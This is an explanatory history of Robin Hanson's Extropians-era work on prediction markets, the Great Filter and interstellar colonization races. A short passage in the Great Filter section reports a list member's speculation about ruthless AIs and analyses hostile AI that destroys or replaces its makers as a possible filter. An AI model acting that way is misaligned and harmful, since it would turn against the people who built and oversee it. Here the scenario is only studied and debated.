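# Robin Hanson on the Extropians list: idea futures, the Great Filter and the singularity debate

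## 1988 to 1995: Betting markets on scientific questions

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University, best known for his work on prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. In the 1990s he tried out that idea, along with arguments about alien life, space colonies and superhuman machines, on a small audience, the readers of the journal *Extropy* and the members of the Extropians email list.

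The Extropians were technological optimists, most of them libertarians, who hoped that science would let people live indefinitely and copy their minds into computers. According to Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* (2000), the philosopher Max More and a friend published fifty copies of the first issue of *Extropy* in 1988, and the email list followed in 1991. Prominent members included the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the young AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, according to *A double feature on the Extropians*.

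Robin Hanson's curriculum vitae lists degrees in physics and the philosophy of science from Chicago in 1984, then research on machine learning at Lockheed and on Bayesian statistics at NASA. In 1993 he went back to graduate school, in social science at Caltech, hoping that a credential would make people listen to his designs for new institutions. He had thought of "idea futures", his name for betting markets on disputed questions, in the autumn of 1988, when *Extropy* was weeks old and the list did not yet exist. He later found readers, critics and eventually programmers through the journal and the list.

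### Popular or right

In 1988 Hanson was working with Xanadu, which wanted to build a publishing system in which readers could easily find every criticism of a document. He began to doubt the plan and looked for other ways to improve how a society settles its arguments. Ars Electronica's *Idea Futures* (1995), a history Hanson wrote with two of the programmers, describes the motive. He and his friends expected that people willing to put up money would back their group's views against "knee-jerk academic critics".

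In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) made the complaint more general. He argued that academics earn publications, grants and tenure by telling a story that other insiders like today. Whether the story later proves correct matters much less, and "I told you so" is little help to someone who has already failed to get tenure. His example was Alfred Wegener, who published the theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an intellectual outcast in 1930, some thirty years before geologists took the theory seriously. Hanson suspected that some of Wegener's peers found the theory plausible but kept quiet to protect their careers.

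With a betting market, Wegener could have offered to bet at odds of 1 to 4, in effect putting the chance that he was right at 20 percent or more. His opponents would have had to accept that number or spend money to lower it, because ridicule would not have changed it. The market would also have paid more to people who were right against the majority, as Hanson wanted. A person who pays 20 cents for a claim that comes true gains 80 cents, while someone who correctly sides with the majority at 80 cents gains only 20.

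Hanson worked out the idea in more detail than the earlier works he listed, which included John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider* and a 1984 paper by Hofstee that treated research policy as a kind of betting.

### How the market works

Hanson (1992) gave *Extropy*'s readers a shorter version in *Idea Futures*. People bet by trading coupons such as "$1 if a person lands on Mars by 2020". For a dollar, a bank sells anyone a pair of coupons, "$1 if A" and "$1 if not A". Exactly one of them will pay, so the bank risks nothing, and it can invest the dollar in the meantime and pass on the return. The customer keeps one coupon and sells the other.

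If the Mars coupon trades at 23 cents, the price implies about a 23 percent chance of a landing. Anyone who thinks the chance is 40 percent expects to make 17 cents on each coupon they buy, and their buying raises the price.

Each coupon specifies an organization to judge whether A happened, a date and a fee. Hanson hoped that most traders would sell before the date to avoid the fee, much as litigants settle out of court. For questions too small to pay for a verdict, he proposed an "audit lottery". Suppose that a market holds $10, the rules cap the judges' share at 10 percent, and a verdict costs $5. The judges could receive only $1, so the bank stakes the whole $10 on a one-in-five chance of $50. If the bank loses, every coupon is void and nobody needs a verdict. If it wins, every coupon is worth five times as much and the judges get their $5. The lottery doesn't change a coupon's expected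 value before the fee, so traders still have an incentive to bet honestly. Hanson conceded that people who dislike risk would avoid the more extreme lotteries.

Research funders could use the same markets to pay for answers to questions they chose, without having to choose which scientists to fund. In a hypothetical case in the 1990 paper, a foundation spends millions subsidizing bets on the mass of the neutrino. The market gives a 4 percent chance that the mass is above a certain value, but a laboratory spends about $300,000 on a measurement and learns that the chance is at most 0.1 percent. It bets against the high mass, publishes its result, waits for other traders to accept it, and then sells its bets to make $400,000. Hanson later called such a subsidy an "information prize".

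### The market maker, with numbers

The subsidy needs a channel into the market. Hanson's was an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell and moves its price after each trade. The appendix to the 1992 article gives the rule. The program keeps a counter, i, which starts at zero, falls by one when the program sells a "$1 if A" coupon and rises by one when it buys one back. The price is

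M(i) = 1 / (1 + exp(i/k))

where k sets how slowly the price moves. With k = 10 the price starts at 50 cents. The first buyer pays M(−1), about 52 cents, and the tenth pays M(−10), about 73 cents.

| Coupons sold | Price of the last one | Total that buyers have paid | Program's loss if A is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.52 | $0.52 | $0.48 |
| 10 | $0.73 | $6.32 | $3.68 |
| 20 | $0.88 | $14.53 | $5.47 |
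| 50 | $0.99 | $43.38 | $6.62 |

The loss levels off because late buyers pay nearly a dollar for a coupon worth a dollar. It never exceeds $6.68, however many coupons people buy. If traders instead sell to the program and A turns out false, the maximum loss is $7.18. Both figures are close to k ln 2, or $6.93, the area under the price curve. A sponsor therefore knows in advance the most the market can cost.

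The printed appendix differs from this in two places. It puts the bound at roughly Qk/2, where Q is the face value of a coupon. That comes to $5 here, which is too low. It also has the program sell at M(j+1), where j is the current count, and buy at the higher price M(j). A trader could then buy a coupon at 47.5 cents, sell it back at 52.5 cents, and repeat until the sponsor ran out of money. Selling at M(j−1), as in the table, prevents this and is presumably what Hanson meant.

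A decade later he rebuilt the device on firmer theory as the logarithmic market scoring rule, set out in papers of 2003 and 2007. A trader who moves the probability of an event from p to p′ receives b ln(p′/p) if the event happens and b ln((1−p′)/(1−p)) if it does not. The second amount is a loss when p′ is higher than p. For a yes-or-no question, this rule produces exactly the 1992 price curve, with b in place of k. Moving the price from 0.50 to 0.73 earns $3.80 if the event happens, against $3.68 in the table, and the difference shrinks to zero as the coupons get smaller. Each trader in effect pays off the previous forecaster, so the sponsor pays only for the improvement between the opening price and the last one.

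The newer rule also handles many linked questions at once. Hanson designed it for the Policy Analysis Market, a US defense research project for betting on political and economic events. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) recounts that the government dropped the project in 2003 after critics attacked it as "terrorism futures". Most in-house corporate markets and play-money exchanges later adopted the rule, according to Midas Oracle's *Prediction Markets Timeline*. In 2000, Hanson proposed his most ambitious extension, "futarchy", a form of government in which elected representatives define national welfare and betting markets pick the policies likely to raise it.

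### The Calgary game

Hanson ended the 1992 article by appealing to *Extropy*'s readers to build idea futures, because perhaps nobody else would. He had designed a board game that he failed to market and an email game that he never finished. Around that time, he burned out on the subject.

In 1994 David McFadzean, a subscriber to the journal and the list, took the article to a discussion group that met in a bar at the University of Calgary. The group first thought of playing on paper, then decided to use the World Wide Web, which was so new that they had to learn it as they went. On July 31 Sean Morgan emailed Hanson that work had begun. Morgan and Mark James had a test version running by August 15, and on September 23 they announced a public version to the Extropians list. According to Ars Electronica, the site had about 30 users after a month and more than 600 by April 11, 1995. That year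 it won the Golden Nica, the top award of the Prix Ars Electronica, a prize for computer art.

Players got $50 a week in play money and could write their own questions. In July 1995 the site offered about 150 claims, on subjects from a cure for AIDS to the O.J. Simpson trial (Los Angeles Daily News 1995). A coupon on Colin Powell running for president cost 21 cents; he did not run. By June 1996 the site, renamed the Foresight Exchange, had over 1,500 players and 200 questions, according to Hanson's *Idea Futures* web page. Kittlitz (1999) told the list in *Status of Idea Futures Project* that plans to turn the software into a business had produced little.

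### Thin, slow and open to abuse

Hanson answered more than thirty objections in the 1990 paper, and several of them still matter.

Few people care about the mass of the neutrino, so a market in it may have almost no traders. Hanson replied that an automated market maker is always there to trade with, and that even $100 of bets gives the public a visible number and the bettors a reason to be honest. But a program that will always trade does not guarantee that anyone informed will turn up. In the example above, someone who is certain of the right answer can win at most about $7. To repay a $300,000 experiment from the same starting price, k would have to be above 430,000. Somebody has to put up that money, so the difficulty becomes finding sponsors rather than traders.

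Scientific questions can also take decades to settle. Hanson pointed out that fifty-year-olds buy forty-year bonds because they can sell the bonds at any time. He estimated that the price of a bet on a question that takes ten years to resolve would move about 1.5 percent a day, similar to a stock. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. A price that starts at 50 cents and ends near zero or a dollar has a total variance of at most 0.25, and spreading that over 3,650 days gives a typical daily move of 0.8 cents, or 1.7 percent of the price. Over a century, the same calculation gives about half a percent a day. Hanson granted that informed traders would find such long-term markets less rewarding, and that someone could hold the price at a false level in the hope of outlasting them.

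Hanson imagined a food manufacturer trying to buy favorable odds to bury evidence that peanut butter is deadly. It would have to keep spending with no obvious limit, and its own employees could secretly bet against it. Later experiments support his view to some extent. In laboratory markets he described with Ryan Oprea and David Porter in 2006, traders who had a financial reason to distort the price did not make it less accurate, because the other traders allowed for this.

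Tampering with the event itself is harder to stop. Hanson thought this a small danger for basic questions about nature, because nobody can change the answers, but he allowed that it might matter in short-term trading. He was right to make that exception. Researchers at Stanford and Singapore Management University found signs that traders had manipulated the price of bitcoin just as five-minute contracts on Polymarket, a large betting exchange, came due (Bulusu 2026, *Prediction markets can be manipulative with shorter trading horizons, study finds*).

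Bets on the end of the world fail for a different reason. A coupon that pays $1 if war destroys civilization pays nothing if there is no war, and if there is one, no bank will be left to honor it. Even people who think the war likely have no reason to buy it at any price, so its price carries no information about the danger. Hanson largely conceded the point. He suggested staking bets in a fund spread across the world economy, which would help if some banks failed but not if everyone died.

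People who want to bet on extinction anyway can reverse the payments by having the optimist pay now and the pessimist pay back more if the date passes safely. Leaving interest aside, a pessimist who sees a 20 percent chance of extinction breaks even by taking $1 today and promising $1.25 later. But this is a loan, and the lender also has to worry about ordinary default, so the terms are a poor measure of anyone's fear of extinction.

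### What the markets have shown

Hanson thought in 1996 that the Foresight Exchange's odds were often too optimistic but did "pretty well considering". David Pennock and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2001, found that its prices were a fair guide to how often claims came true, even though players had only their reputations at stake.

The scientific use took much longer. *Gambling Can Save Science!* (2015), a Marginal Revolution post by Hanson's colleagues, observed that in 25 years people had applied prediction markets to elections, film revenues and corporate sales, but hardly at all to science. The exception it reported was betting on whether published findings would replicate, meaning whether a fresh study would find the same effect. These replication markets descend in part from the Calgary group. Ken Kittlitz, one of its members, had worked with Johan Almenberg and Thomas Pfeiffer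 on a laboratory test, published as *An Experiment on Prediction Markets in Science* (2009). The economist Anna Dreber then had the idea of betting on replications over drinks with Almenberg and Pfeiffer.

Dreber's team chose studies that the Reproducibility Project, an effort to repeat 100 psychology experiments, was about to test, and recruited psychologists to trade on the results. This design avoids most of Hanson's difficulties because the answer comes soon, the new experiment settles the bets instead of judges, and the traders know the field.

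*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects of this kind, covering 103 findings. If a price above 50 counts as a forecast of success, the markets were right in 76 of 104 cases, or 73 percent. A survey was right in 68 of 103, or 66 percent. Both counts appear in *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes in the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's next-generation social science programme*.

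That is a small margin for the extra work of running a market. Simply Statistics' *Prediction Markets for Science* (2015) had already asked what problem such markets solve. In the later *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, survey answers and market prices for 41 experiments had a correlation of 0.90. If surveying experts gives nearly the same answer as having them bet, the benefit for this kind of question comes mostly from consulting them at all. Hanson's case for betting was strongest where experts have reasons to distort their answers, and an anonymous survey about other people's experiments gives them few such reasons.

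The largest test came from DARPA, the defense agency that had dropped the Policy Analysis Market. Its SCORE program began in 2019, drew claims from 3,900 social science papers, and had two teams, one of them called Replication Markets, collect human forecasts of which claims would replicate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes the later attempts to replicate 274 of the claims. About half of the attempts succeeded, and the human experts' forecasts were reasonably accurate, according to PAA's *Collection of Papers Reporting SCORE Outcomes* (2026).

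Software is now also being tested at predicting whether research findings will replicate. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* describes a public contest for automated methods. In the first round, none of the ten teams did better than answering "50 percent" every time. In the second, all fifteen teams had a model that did.

Outside science, betting markets have grown a great deal. In 1996 Hanson complained that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator, demanded an expensive review and a physical trading pit. The commission licensed the online exchange Kalshi in 2020, and after losing in court in 2024, it stopped trying to block Kalshi's election contracts. State gambling regulators then began challenging sports contracts.

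Srinivasan (2026) reports in *Event contract data used as probability gauge, Kalshi study finds* that prices in 2.24 million resolved markets behaved more like probabilities as the event came closer. This is a drawback for Hanson's purposes, since a forecast of a scientific result is most useful years ahead. Kalshi contracts priced under ten cents, the range in which an unpopular scientific theory would trade, were also overpriced. Buyers lost more than 60 percent of their money, so these claims came true less than half as often as their prices implied, although the bias seems to be shrinking.

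A market's accuracy does not seem to depend on its size. The forecasting company Hypermind had only 1,141 resolved markets in twelve years, but Servan-Schreiber (2026) rates it as accurate as its two much larger competitors in the company's own report, *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*. This favors Hanson's view that small markets can work.

Very little of today's betting by volume, though, serves the purpose he had in mind. Sport made up most of Kalshi's trading in 2025. The exchange also promotes its prices as economic forecasts, and *Kalshi banks on its predictions’ accuracy* (Hoffman, 2026) compares its odds on a Federal Reserve decision with those from the futures market. People would bet on these questions without any subsidy. Hanson guessed in 1990 that fewer people follow science than football, so his plan depended on research funders paying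 for the markets. They have done so in a few projects, such as the replication studies and SciCast, a science and technology forecasting site that Hanson helped design and US intelligence funded until 2015. No major funder has replaced grants with information prizes.

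## 1996 to 1998: The Great Filter

In August 1996, Hanson brought the Extropians list the puzzle now called the Fermi paradox, which is why no visitors have come from other stars. The physicist Enrico Fermi had raised it over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, when he asked where everybody was. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, note that even slow ships could cross the Milky Way in about 100 million years, roughly a hundredth of the galaxy's age.

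In *The Great Filter*, an essay he first drafted in 1996, Hanson (1998) asked what the Fermi paradox implies about humanity's future. Earlier writers had mostly used the paradox to argue about whether to search for aliens.

### The argument

Life on Earth tends to fill every niche it can reach. A few members of one species are enough to settle a new niche, and if they succeed, their descendants multiply. Human societies have behaved similarly. When imperial China gave up exploring for a time, Europeans carried on. If travel between stars is possible, some descendants of a civilization like ours would probably go, even if most preferred to stay at home. Hanson put the chance that our civilization will expand to other stars within a million years at more than one in a thousand.

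He also expected such an expansion to be visible. Colonists would want matter and energy, and if they turned a star's asteroids into solar collectors, they would change the star's light. Yet Jupiter has not been taken apart, and astronomers can explain the stars and galaxies they see without invoking life. A later survey of 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilization was using more than 85 percent of the starlight, according to *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018).

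The visible universe holds about 10^22 stars, and apparently none of them has produced an expansion that has reached us. The chance that any one star will do so must therefore be tiny, not much more than 1 in 10^22. At least one step between dead matter and visible expansion is far harder than it looks. Hanson called the whole obstacle the Great Filter, and listed nine steps, which he did not consider complete:

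1. A suitable star system, with organic chemicals
2. Something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. Simple single-celled life
4. Complex single-celled life
5. Sex
6. Multi-celled life
7. Big-brained animals that use tools
8. Humanity's present stage
9. An explosion of colonization

Biologists had plausible accounts of how life got through the early steps, and technological optimists had a plausible account of how it could get through the last, colonizing space. Together these accounts imply many visible alien civilizations, but we see none, so at least one of the accounts is wrong. If the early steps were easy, the difficulty must lie between our present stage and interstellar colonization.

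This is why Hanson thought finding independent life elsewhere would be bad news. Fossil microbes with a separate origin from ours would suggest that steps 2 and 3 are easy, and a radio signal from another civilization would suggest that every step up to step 8 is. Either discovery would leave fewer past steps where the filter could be. By the same reasoning, a failed search for signals is mildly good news.

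### Five locks

If a past step was so unlikely that it should have taken trillions of years, it seems odd that it happened on Earth within a few hundred million. Hanson answered this with a model the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1983, in which evolution has to complete several "hard steps" in order, each expected to take much longer than a planet stays habitable.

Hanson's example is a person with one hour to open five combination locks by trial and error. The locks have from one to five dials, so each takes ten times as long as the one before. These figures imply that only about one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. The last column of the table gives the average times in those successes.

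| Lock | Expected time, in hours | Average time when all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | | 0.24 |

The fifth lock is ten times harder than the fourth, but when the person opens every lock within the hour, it takes no longer on average. If lock i has an expected time of 1/f_i, the probability density for opening it after a time t_i is f_i exp(−f_i t_i). For a hard lock, f_i t_i is close to zero, so the density is nearly f_i for any t_i. Every way of dividing the hour among the hard locks and the time left over is then about equally likely. With n hard locks opened in a window of length T, each lock and the time left over take T/(n+1) on average. Harder locks don't change these averages, but they lower the chance of finishing in time, which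 is about f_1 f_2 … f_n T^n / n!.

The fossil record is subject to the same selection effect, because only a planet where every step succeeded has anyone to study its fossils. Earth's fairly steady progress is therefore compatible with astronomically unlikely steps, but it is not evidence for them, since the steps would be spaced the same way if each were a thousand times harder.

### Eleven steps at one in a hundred

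Hanson found about five roughly equal periods in the record. Life appeared within about 0.5 billion years of the Earth's cooling, and large complex cells about 2.0 billion years after that. Evolution sped up 0.8 billion years later, perhaps because of sex. Multi-celled animals appeared after another 0.5 billion years and humans after another 0.6 billion.

Some of these delays may have had other causes. Complex cells need oxygen, which could build up only after the iron in the oceans had rusted, so part of the two billion years may have been a wait for oxygen. After allowing for such complications, Hanson settled on roughly seven to nine hard steps, about 0.3 billion years apart.

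He then added two steps to nine biological ones: having the right star and planet, and not self-destructing at our stage. A planet passes or fails each of these two only once. If the eleven steps average one chance in a hundred, the chance of passing them all is (1/100)^11, or 10^-22, which is the size of the filter.

Hanson treated a 1 percent chance of a biological step as an expected wait of thirty billion years, or a hundred times 0.3 billion. That conversion is somewhat off. By the formula above, nine such steps in a window of three billion years have a combined chance of about 3 in 10^15, not the 1 in 10^18 used in his calculation. To get that figure, the average wait for each step would have to be about seventy billion years. The error hardly affects the argument, because nobody knows the true waits even to within a factor of a thousand.

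A prediction about the Earth's future has fared worse. Nine steps at this spacing imply that the planet will stay habitable for only about another 0.3 billion years on average, but Mills and colleagues cite estimates of 1.0 to 1.9 billion. If the remaining time follows the exponential distribution that Hanson assumed, the chance of at least one billion years is less than 4 percent, so these estimates favor fewer hard steps.

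The filter need not be spread evenly, and Hanson thought that most of it lay in the past, in the evolution of life and intelligence, because people understand those steps least. He was unimpressed by theories in which advanced civilizations all become peaceful and stop growing. Even if war or ecological collapse destroyed all but one in a million civilizations, most of the filter would still need another explanation.

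### The draft on the list

List members saw the essay while Hanson was still revising it. Michael Wiik suggested that civilizations might explore software worlds instead of space. Hanson replied in a post headed *The Great Filter* (August 13, 1996) that even people who live in virtual reality will want more and more hardware to run it on. Niklas Bostrom, now better known as Nick, suggested that advanced life might expand in ways we cannot see. Hanson thought that some of that life would still want our planets' mass and the sun's energy. He accepted another of Bostrom's points, about what we can infer from the failure to detect signals, and cited him for it in the draft.

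Hanson introduced the hard-step argument in another post titled *The Great Filter* (August 22, 1996), using four tasks instead of five locks. At the time, he counted seven steps in all, each with an average chance of one in a thousand, and expected the Earth to stay habitable for about another billion years. His revised count made that forecast worse.

Two days later, when a reader questioned an earlier version, Hanson replied in *Re: The Great Filter* (August 24, 1996) that his views had "changed greatly" since. The reader thought engineering on the scale of whole stars might be impossible, and Hanson pointed to the more modest asteroid collectors. The reader also suggested that new technology might make societies permanently stable and able to suppress colonization. Hanson answered that if even one civilization in a thousand escaped this, an enormous filter would remain. His reply works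 well if civilizations develop independently, but less well if the first one to expand can impose its rules on the rest, a possibility the finished essay discusses.

The same reader thought Hanson trusted social science too much in predicting the behavior of beings who could redesign their own motives. Hanson replied that one could say the same about the conservation of energy. The comparison is weak, since physicists have tested energy conservation far more widely than anyone has tested theories of society. He argued more convincingly that as people become more varied, it becomes more likely that someone will try to colonize.

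In September a member named Hara Ra wondered whether the filter lay ahead, in ruthless AIs or self-copying machines. Hanson wrote in another *Re: The Great Filter* post (September 21, 1996) that if the whole filter lay ahead, humanity would have only a 1 in 10^20 chance of starting a wave of colonization, "a truly terrifying prospect" for an Extropian. He thought that in that case people should become obsessed with finding and avoiding possible disasters.

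### Does the silence need explaining?

The Drake equation, the usual way to estimate the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy, multiplies seven factors, including the share of habitable planets where life begins. Sandberg and colleagues argue that the Fermi paradox comes from using a single best guess for each factor. In their simplified example, nine factors each lie between 0 and 0.2. Setting them all at 0.1 gives one civilization per billion stars, or about 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion, so an empty galaxy is practically impossible. Drawing each factor at random from its range leaves the galaxy empty 21 percent of the time, because a few low draws can make civilizations extremely rare.

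Their main estimate allows for enormous uncertainty about how easily life begins. Before accounting for the lack of any sign of aliens, it gives a 52 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and 38 percent that we are alone in the observable universe. Accounting for it raises the first figure to between 53 and 99.6 percent and the second to between 39 and 85 percent. Failed radio searches raise the figures only a little, while the absence of interstellar settlement raises them a great deal.

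This makes the empty sky less surprising but doesn't remove the filter. The three conclude that the unlikely step is probably in the past, most likely the origin of life, which is close to Hanson's view. Their result depends on the past steps being much more uncertain than the future ones. It could change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the past to less than seven orders of magnitude.

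Mills and colleagues question whether the hard steps were in fact unlikely. The most popular candidates are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, which suggests that it was unlikely. But other lineages may have taken the same step and died out. Plants descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago, and an amoeba called *Paulinella* did something similar about 100 million years ago. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, and if these had died out early enough, nobody would know that it had happened twice. The first species to take a step may also have crowded out later ones. Humans may have appeared late because the Earth took billions of years to become suitable for them.

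The team does not claim to have disproved the hard-step model, but it describes the Great Filter as depending on that model, which is not quite right. Hanson inferred the filter from the empty sky and used hard steps to explain how most of it could be behind us. His argument becomes more worrying without hard steps, because if evolution reliably produces something like humans once a planet is ready, then either such planets are very rare or the filter is ahead of us.

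### Reasons to look ahead

Katja Grace argued in 2010 that our own existence is evidence for a later filter. Suppose that on one theory a single planet in the visible universe reaches our stage, and on another a billion do but almost all of them then fail. The sky looks empty on both theories, but the self-indication assumption favors theories in proportion to how many observers in our situation they imply, so it favors the second by a billion to one.

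Critics object that the rule would make a cosmologist almost certain of whichever theory implied the most observers, before making any measurements. Philosophers still disagree about the rule, and anyone who rejects it can reject this argument for a late filter.

If the filter is ahead, it may be hard to avoid by planning. Carl Shulman pointed out in 2012 that other civilizations at our stage would probably have thought of the same precautions, and that nearly all of them failed anyway. Suppose there were ten billion such civilizations, and one in a hundred adopted a plan that worked one time in ten. Ten million would have expanded, but we see none. Our adopting a plan is therefore a reason to doubt it, unless the plan is very unusual.

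This objection is strong only if the future filter is huge. In Hanson's calculation, ten past steps, each with a 1 percent chance of success, would leave about 100 civilizations at our stage among 10^22 stars. A precaution that raised their chance of surviving from 1 to 2 percent would be consistent with our seeing no other civilizations, and would be well worth taking.

Hostile AI is a poor candidate for the filter, as Grace also noted in 2010. An AI that replaced its makers could spread to other stars, and astronomers would see its solar collectors as easily as any other civilization's. Hostile AI would explain why we see no aliens only if AIs destroyed their makers and then almost always stayed at home or broke down. The absence of visible aliens therefore provides little evidence about how dangerous AI is.

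*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) proposes that machines may expand without being noticed, and favors searching for alien artifacts and weak signals as well as for galaxies full of giant energy collectors. If this is right, an empty-looking sky is much weaker evidence of a filter. Hanson's own 1998 model of colonization raises a similar difficulty, because a region that colonists have already passed can look empty in it.

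### Grabby aliens

Hanson revised his account with Martin and two other co-authors in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). The paper starts from the observation that humans seem to have arrived early. Most stars will outlast the Sun, some lasting about two thousand times as long. If life needs several hard steps, the longest-lasting planets have by far the best chance of producing it. With six steps, humans are among the earliest 11 percent of advanced life even if no planet stays habitable for more than ten billion years, and among the earliest 1 percent if some planets last for over a trillion.

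The paper's explanation is that "grabby" civilizations set a deadline for others to appear. They expand steadily, visibly change the space they occupy, and keep others from arising there. If they will eventually fill the universe, anyone who sees an empty sky must have appeared before these civilizations reached them.

The model has three parameters. The chance that a grabby civilization has appeared in a given region by time t grows as (t/k)^n, and existing ones expand at speed s.

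- The power n comes from the number of hard steps. The team uses 6 as its middle estimate and 3 to 12 as the plausible range.
- The timescale k comes from treating humanity's date as typical of the dates when grabby civilizations appear.
- The speed s must be a large fraction of the speed of light. Slower civilizations would take up large areas of our sky, whereas the light from very fast ones arrives only shortly before they do.

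On these assumptions, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and our descendants could meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now. Each civilization will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the paper's average of 10^8 stars per galaxy, that is very roughly one such civilization for every 10^13 to 3 × 10^15 stars, which would make the filter over a million times weaker than Hanson's 10^-22. People like us can exist only where colonists haven't yet arrived, so an empty sky is weaker evidence than he had assumed in 1996.

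We are unlikely to find quieter neighbors. If quiet civilizations last a million years on average, we should expect even one other to have ever existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 turn grabby. To expect one to be active there now, the fraction must be below about one in ten million. A signal from a neighbor would therefore still be bad news for anyone who hopes humanity will expand.

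The estimates depend on hard steps and on counting planets around small, long-lived stars as possible homes for life. If Mills and colleagues are right about hard steps, or if most of those planets are barren, humans may not be early.

### Mars, then and now

In the month Hanson began posting his drafts, NASA's David McKay and colleagues reported possible traces of ancient microbes in a Martian meteorite, ALH84001. Hanson thought that if Martian life had begun independently, the step from dead matter to simple cells must be fairly easy, unless the two planets had shared some unusual environment. Removing that step from his eleven-step calculation would mean that the other ten had to average about a one in 160 chance each. But if a rock had carried life from one planet to the other, the discovery would provide little evidence about the filter.

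Most researchers came to favor explanations for the meteorite's features that don't involve life. The best evidence of past life on Mars now comes from Cheyava Falls, a mudstone that NASA's Perseverance rover examined in 2024. JPL's *NASA Says Mars Rover Discovered Potential Biosignature Last Year* (2025) describes spots containing two iron minerals, vivianite and greigite, which on Earth often occur near decaying matter or come from microbes. Heat or acid can also produce them, but the rocks show no sign of either. The team considers explanations without life less likely than before but cannot rule them out.

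This is stronger evidence than the meteorite provided, partly because the rover studied the rock where it formed, while ALH84001 had spent thousands of years in Antarctica. In 2026 researchers reported complex carbon in Cheyava Falls and in a second rock about 100 meters away. Kyle Uckert, a co-leader of the study, said that the finding favors neither a living nor a non-living origin (Geo News, *Nasa rover takes a closer look at organic carbon on Mars*, 2026).

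Uckert wants the samples brought to Earth for better tests. To help answer Hanson's question, the tests would have to show that Mars had life and that it began separately from life on Earth. Grossman (2026), in *NASA seems to be backing away from hunting for life on Mars*, reports that NASA's changing priorities have left the future of the search uncertain.

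## 1998: Interstellar competition and the singularity debate

The Great Filter argument depends on what beings with far better technology than ours would choose to do. Hanson (1998) tried to predict those choices with economics instead of intuition in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, which he announced on the Extropians list in March. That September, list members spent two weeks debating the singularity, a predicted period of drastic change that begins when someone creates greater-than-human intelligence. Both discussions raised the question of whether ordinary social science can predict how minds much more capable than ours would behave.

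### A race without property rights

In Hanson's model, colonists send probes to empty star systems, and each probe that lands builds a colony that later launches its own probes. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty system, so the first to land gets it. Colonists vary in what they want, colonies make their own decisions, and the process goes on for a very long time. After many generations, the colonists at the frontier will descend from those who moved fastest, whatever the first colonists wanted. Hanson hoped to use this selection effect to predict frontier behavior without knowing anything else about the colonists' minds.

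Let x be the distance between a colony and its successor, and T the time between their landings, which includes both growth and flight. The leading edge maximizes

x / T, provided that N / A ≥ 1

where N is the number of probes a colony launches and A is the number it must launch for one to survive on average. Waiting longer allows a colony to launch more probes, while flying farther kills more of them. At the frontier, N/A is exactly one. If two probes per colony survived, some colonists could leave a little earlier or fly a little farther, accept the extra losses, and pull ahead. Deaths in flight therefore cancel all the growth at the colonies.

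This makes tough probes extremely valuable. Suppose the danger per light-year is constant and one plain probe in a trillion survives the trip. Halving the danger raises the chance of survival to its square root, one in a million, so a million of the tougher probes would yield as many survivors on average as a trillion plain ones. Halving the danger again reduces the number needed to a thousand.

The colonists "burn" resources by turning whatever they can use quickly into probes. Nearly all the probes die, and the colonists gain only an earlier arrival. They leave behind anything that takes too long to exploit, including most starlight. Hanson compared them to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves the thick trunks. Colonists who fall behind still share the values of those at the frontier and hurry after them.

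A region that colonists passed long ago could therefore look empty, with an occasional untouched system like ours. This is hard to reconcile with the Great Filter essay's premise that colonization would be visible. Hanson did expect a visible "wall" of activity at the frontier, but it might be very far away, and the other evidence he predicted, such as rubbish and dead probes, would be hard to find.

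List members doubted that a region would stay empty. Hanson had told Wei Dai, a cryptographer, that neighboring regions would have to keep up with one another even if each coordinated its own colonists. Dai suggested the pressure would apply only at their borders and might leave the interiors untouched. Hanson doubted this would last, but said someone would have to model it. Eugene Leitl asked where the artifacts were, and argued that some pioneers would mutate into squatters and others would follow. Hanson found this plausible and admitted he hadn't modeled it.

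Leitl's objection is serious. A second wave moving at 79 percent of the first one's speed would cover about half its volume, by the paper's own estimate, and could live on what the first wave left. Hanson had argued in 1996 that a few colonists willing to behave differently are enough to fill a niche. If that also applies to abandoned systems, they fill up again, so the paper's explanation of the empty sky fails and the premise of the Great Filter still holds.

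Later critics questioned whether colonists would burn so many resources. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists make many short hops, which gives selection many generations to work, while probes that fly straight to distant galaxies need only a few. Sandberg also calculates that reaching the highest practical speeds takes a tiny share of the resources within reach. He makes an exception for rivals already at the speed limit, who might launch enormous numbers of probes, each with a small chance of winning. He also warns that colonists who set out without agreed rules could still waste many resources.

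Carl Shulman argued that colonists who want to create happy lives could expand almost as fast as colonists who want only to expand. They could race until no unclaimed systems remained in reach and then turn to what they cared about. The instructions to do so would add almost nothing to a probe's mass. A probe slowed by one part in a trillion would fall only a hundredth of a light-year behind over ten billion light-years. The race also can't go on forever, because the universe is expanding. Hanson agreed that this could work for colonists with enough foresight and self-control. Selection might then determine how fast the frontier moves, but we could infer little from it about what happens behind the frontier.

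### Thirty-four invitations

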